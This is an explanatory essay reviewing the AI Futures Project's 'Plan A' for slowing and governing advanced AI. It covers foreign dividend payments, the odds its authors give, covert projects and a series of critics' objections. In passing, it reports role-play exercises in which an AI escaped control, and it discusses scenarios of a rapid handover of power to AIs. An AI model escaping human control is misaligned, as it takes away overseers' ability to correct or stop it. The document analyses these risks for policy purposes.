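The scenario's offers to other governments are large, though Alexander calls them "a nice gesture". At first the United States pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults abroad, excluding China, which has its own AI boom. That totals $4.8 trillion a year, more than twenty times what rich countries now give in official aid. By 2035 the average annual payment per adult reaches $10,000.

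Americans would gain much more than people abroad. If the foreign payments began alongside the first American dividend, an American adult would at first receive about 38 times as much as a foreign adult, and by 2035 a hundred times as much. People abroad would be far richer than they are today, but they would be less and less able to compete with Americans for anything scarce, such as land or rare metals.

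Earlier proposals relied on companies or alliances. In the Windfall Clause of 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these became enormous relative to the world economy. A company might make this promise readily because such profits seem unlikely, then try to escape it if they arrive. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, from 2024, would have the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and keep AI chips from countries that did not. Plan A makes a similar offer but includes China from the start.

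In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues that governments should start planning a global dividend system now. A permanent institution with its own income would be harder to cut off than a yearly payment from Washington, but the United States would have to agree to fund it.

#### Are the promises credible?

The foreign payments are the least secure part of the offer. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, within six months of a change of president in 2025. Plan A has no court or council that an unpaid country could appeal to.

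Access to AI is easier to provide, because an extra user costs little, but the provider can withdraw it overnight. A country with full access to a model can also use it for harm as well as for medicine, a difficulty Oxford researchers named in the subtitle of their December 2025 *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, "Balancing Access and Safety".

Data centres on a country's territory are probably worth more to it than either promise, because it can tax them or threaten to cut off their electricity. Countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the world's compute by 2040, which would give them some bargaining power, though the poorest would probably host very little of it.

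Governments could also tax what their citizens pay to foreign AI companies. Taxes on robots or domestic compute would miss much of this money, because it leaves the country as licence fees. The United States has resisted similar taxes. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Mid-sized economies would be in a stronger position if they pooled their chips and researchers to build leading models of their own. Plan A's public research would make this easier.

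Plan A's permits could provide a better guarantee. The members could give every country a fixed allocation of permits for chips and robots, which it could auction at home or sell to American and Chinese companies. A poor country would then own something that companies needed, and would not have to wait for a payment each year. The United States could still refuse to honour the permits, but doing so would break the limits it relied on to restrain China.

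#### The other two plans

The MIRI agreement would produce fewer gains to share. If AI stopped improving, many of the jobs expected to disappear under Plan A would survive, along with the influence they give people, but the world would also give up the cures and cheap goods. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A country that joined would mainly gain safety, and it could keep using existing models.

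*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence, which does not require any state to pay another. A country without chip factories or leading AI companies would have to buy access from a country that had them, on whatever terms it could get.

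## How the parts add up, and which the critics think weakest

Plan A's dividend depends on governments adopting the plan, and its authors think they probably won't. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors see a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Friedman reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%, perhaps because they were judging the plan more narrowly. The company blog Timewell repeats Friedman's range and adds that the authors think the most likely course is Plan D, the unrestrained race, which they give a 25–50% chance.

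### What the authors' numbers assume

The estimates for the whole plan come from different people and depend on different conditions:

| Estimate | Whose it is | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it | The authors | Nothing |
| 15% chance of total catastrophe | Kokotajlo | Governments carry out Plan A |
| 95% chance of a great future | One author | Governments carry out Plan A well for ten years |
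| 50% chance of a great future | The same author | Governments only cap compute for ten years |
| 20% chance of a great future | The same author | No slowdown |

The first two estimates together give a 4–17% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A and also avoid catastrophe.

Kokotajlo's 15% estimate is hard to reconcile with the team's estimate of a 50% risk that a deal collapses or seriously weakens within ten years. If half of deals failed and half of those failures ended in catastrophe, the failures alone would produce a 25% risk. Either he expects most failures to be mild, or the 15% applies only to a deal that holds. The second seems more likely, because he thinks people would probably lose control of AI in a race, and a collapsed deal could restart that race.

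The 95% also assumes that the deal holds. Suppose half of all deals last ten years and go well, while the rest end no better than having no slowdown. The chance of a great future is then

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%

Governments would probably run some of the surviving deals badly. If half of those turned out like the simple cap on compute, the chance would fall to about 46%. That is still more than twice the 20% chance without a slowdown, so by this author's numbers a deal is worth trying even if it is as fragile as the team expects.

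### Breakdown and covert projects

Adding the same author's 20% risk from covert projects to the 50% risk of breakdown would give 70%, but that would be right only if the two never happened together. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%

If every dangerous covert project also ended the deal, the chance would be only 50%. Some overlap between the two failures is likely, because a government that discovered a rival's secret project might well leave the deal.

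Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in three or four of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 role-playing exercises, an AI escaped and the frightened players agreed to shut down most AI development. But the United States, China or both kept a small secret project going. Time ran out before the players could see how it would end.

None of these totals is the chance of a catastrophe, because some breakdowns would do little harm and governments might stop a covert project in time. To rank the two dangers, the author also compares how badly each would turn out, and estimates that breakdowns turn out better by a factor of about 1.3. If that means a covert project does 1.3 times as much harm, multiplying probability by harm gives:

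| Assumption | Breakdown | Covert project |
|---|---|---|
| The author's estimates | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.20 × 1.3 = 0.26 |
| Covert risk doubles to 40% | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.40 × 1.3 = 0.52 |
| Breakdown risk halves to 25% | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.20 × 1.3 = 0.26 |

The author's numbers make breakdown nearly twice as dangerous as covert projects. Doubling the risk from covert projects or halving the risk of breakdown would narrowly reverse the ranking. The team is uncertain enough about covert projects that it is easy to imagine that risk being twice as high, for example if thieves could copy a leading model's weights.

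The ranking may also change with time. A steady risk that reaches 50% in ten years is already 29% after five. The team's central estimate is that a covert project needs more than a decade. Breakdown should therefore be the main danger at first, and covert projects should matter more the longer the deal lasts.

### Mistakes by regulators and leaders

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, and neither number covers this. He considers a breakdown the second most likely. He worries most about the early years, before scientists and regulators have had time to learn from the published research.

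One essayist who admires the plan thinks it lacks a layer for deciding what the inspectors' evidence means. A gap in the chip records might be an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project. A safety case might be sound, or the people who wrote it might have wanted too much to believe it. In the failures the scenario describes, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to companies, officials underestimate risks because they want to succeed, and a leader decides to scale up and dares the world to stop him. The threat of losing data centres can deter a government from deliberate cheating, but it does little when officials sincerely persuade themselves to dismiss a warning.

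The essayist wants leaders to commit in advance to rules of conduct, such as telling the truth when it is costly and repairing the harm they cause. This seems a weak remedy, since a leader who can explain away a warning can also explain away a broken promise. Governments might do better to agree in advance which test results would stop a release. Total research transparency would let outside scientists see the same evidence, so an official who ignored such a result would have to do so in public.

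Another exercise shows why the worry is reasonable. AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they did not think they could safely align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives told them to go faster because otherwise their rivals would win. Under Plan A, chief executives would have less reason to fear their rivals, but they could still want the good news to be true.

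Nate Soares of MIRI expects researchers to make this mistake too. In comments Zvi quotes, he predicts people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks an honest researcher would conclude that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but that people would be unlikely to listen. Soares still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He hopes Plan A would produce enough evidence to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

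The essayist also asks how people would treat the AIs. Plan A gives them welfare teams, payment and the right to refuse tasks they find aversive, but mainly to win their cooperation. The scenario includes calculations of the economic effects of holding AIs at expert level for years, but no discussion of whether this is fair to them. One critic in Zvi's survey thinks AIs will not cooperate with people who treat them as enemies throughout. Zvi agrees that continuing to treat them this way would be a serious mistake, but thinks governments could correct it without changing the main strategy.

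### Is the story too optimistic?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, calls its approach "selective optimism". His main example is the handover of power. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and governments hand over control in 2040. Ngo doubts that most people could understand and consent to this so quickly. Readers cannot tell whether the authors want such a fast handover or think nothing slower is feasible. He also fears that when a safety group presents this pace as the hopeful outcome, it makes a slower handover look politically impossible.

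Zvi says the authors would prefer a slower handover too, so this part of the dispute is largely about presentation. Larsen answers that a supplement separates the scenario's hopes from its predictions. Ngo also suggested removing the dates, but Zvi thinks critics would then have complained about the lack of dates.

The objection is more serious when it concerns the governments' wise decisions, which 1a3orn could not class as either a forecast or a hope. The authors can reply that they also wrote branches in which China cheats and regulators approve a flawed safety case. This shows that they know how the plan might fail, but it doesn't make the successful branch any more likely.

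Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first felt that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He later decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was the best available. Kokotajlo himself calls three essential parts unlikely: a major deal with China, making companies go much slower than they could, and total research transparency. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of 37% to 58% for all three to have a 5–20% chance.

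Those probabilities are high for things he calls unlikely, so the estimate makes more sense if the three tend to happen together. A disaster that frightened governments into a deal would also make it easier to restrain companies. Zvi compares this with Covid, when governments adopted lockdowns and paid out trillions of dollars, which had seemed impossible shortly before. Partial versions would also count as "something like" Plan A. Greenblatt, one of the authors, thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a lot even without the rest.

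### If superintelligence is not near

Zvi thinks the loudest objection to Plan A, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. He disagrees, but says anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years.

The writer Ramez Naam argues that returns to AI research diminish too steeply for software to improve itself explosively. Ngo thinks an explosion is possible but sees a wide gap between AI's test scores and its effects on the world. He expects that in 10 to 20 years, control of AI will matter about as much to world politics as control of the American or Chinese armed forces does today. That would be a very fast change by historical standards, but it would not allow anyone to take over the world in a few months.

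Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that predictions that deep learning will stall have a terrible record, because researchers have usually overcome each supposed barrier within a couple of years. He also estimates that AI able to do nearly every job might earn $40 trillion a year, and that companies would earn perhaps $1 trillion to $4 trillion a year when they first built it. OpenAI's revenue has grown about threefold a year, and would reach that range in the early 2030s if that growth continued.

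Revenue is indirect evidence, since customers could pay trillions for AI that still couldn't do every job. Kokotajlo's reply to Ngo is stronger. He says AI already speeds up AI research, which is a real-world effect and probably the most important one. It is also the effect that would produce an intelligence explosion.

Governments do not need to be certain before they act. Let q be the chance that superintelligence is near, G the gain from Plan A if it is, and L the loss from Plan A if it isn't. The plan is worthwhile if qG > (1 − q)L, or

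q > L/(G + L)

On the cautious calculation above, a deal raises the chance of a great future from 20% to 46%, so G is 26 points. If an unnecessary deal did harm equivalent to losing 2 points, governments should act when q is above 7%; if the harm were equivalent to 10 points, they should act only when q is above 28%. Both harm figures are invented, and critics of Plan A mostly think the harm would be large. The limits on progress might do little harm in a world where AI improved slowly anyway, because Plan A allows roughly the historical pace. But countries would still have to accept the inspections, data centres that a rival could destroy, and the ban on new open-weight models.

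#### Agreeing on triggers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he does not know which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that the two camps agree now on events that would make a slowdown acceptable, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Sceptics could sign because they expect none of these events, and supporters of a slowdown because they expect some of them. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because AI companies have already crossed many supposed red lines.

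Timing is also difficult. In Plan A's scenario, governments sign the deal in 2029, before most people lose their jobs. If they had waited for 25% unemployment, AI might already have taken over AI research. A trigger based on how much of that research AI does would give more warning, though companies would have to let outsiders measure it.

#### The danger from governments

Naam thinks Plan A is likely to lead to authoritarian rule, even though that isn't its aim, and that its rules violate the spirit of American protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He would rather have independent audits and a society in which many companies and institutions check one another.

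In their 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Kokotajlo that these powers might look like a bad bargain to someone who expected slow progress or easy alignment. He called this "totally false". He argued that even if AIs were easy to control, a company six months ahead could gain overwhelming power through an intelligence explosion, and that Plan A prevents such an explosion.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks alignment is easy, but not to someone who thinks progress will be slow. If no intelligence explosion is coming, a six-month lead is never decisive, and Plan A gives governments new powers to prevent something that would not have happened.

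### Which part each critic would fix first

Most of the critics make several objections. The table gives the weakness that each ranks first or emphasises most:

| Critic | Weakest part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn | Settling disputes | Governments have only bargaining and threats |
| Friedman | Reaching a deal | Terms that suit one side are unacceptable to the other |
| Davidson | Destroying data centres | Governments would lose too much by doing it |
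| Soares | Alignment research | Researchers would reach wrong answers and press on |
| The essayist | Leaders' judgement | Leaders can explain evidence away |
| Ngo | The scenario's optimism | Readers cannot tell hopes from concessions |
| Naam | The premise | An intelligence explosion is improbable |

Some of these problems are hard to fix together. A court with binding powers would answer 1a3orn's objection, but Friedman expects governments to guard their sovereignty, so fewer might sign. Soares wants tighter limits on AI than Plan A has, and Naam wants looser ones.

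None of these critics ranks inspections as the weakest part, although Friedman does not think they are ready. He says that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could begin today by sending people to check that the chips are switched off and cold to the touch. He expects a crash programme to take 6 to 18 months to get the monitored data centres working. The chips could not serve customers until then, so the delay would be expensive.

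### What Kokotajlo would change

Kokotajlo's main change to the scenario would be to have the United States regulate its own companies before it approaches China, in case AI advances faster than it does in the story. The scenario's deal comes in 2029, but his median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that the deal would come too late to prevent it. A breakthrough during the negotiations could also make the deal too late, but domestic rules might already be slowing American companies by then.

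He has mixed feelings about the scenario's ending, which moves quickly into a transhumanist future and alarmed many readers. Part of him wants to leave it out. But he also thinks people should consider what advanced AI makes possible and, if they don't like it, work out what they would prefer.

He would keep total research transparency, although he thinks it is probably the least likely part of the plan. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but he does not trust the auditors. If governments could not slow down for ten years without simply trusting China, he would want a faster plan.

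In *Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen asks other people to write scenarios for competing plans. He says nobody has publicly worked through any of them in nearly as much depth as Plan A. One such plan is the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. They list its drawbacks, including the risk that inspections leak sensitive information, and think it carries less danger of authoritarian rule than the present course. A year-by-year scenario would test that claim by showing who ran the Coalition Technical Body in its twentieth year, and what happened when the two founders disagreed.
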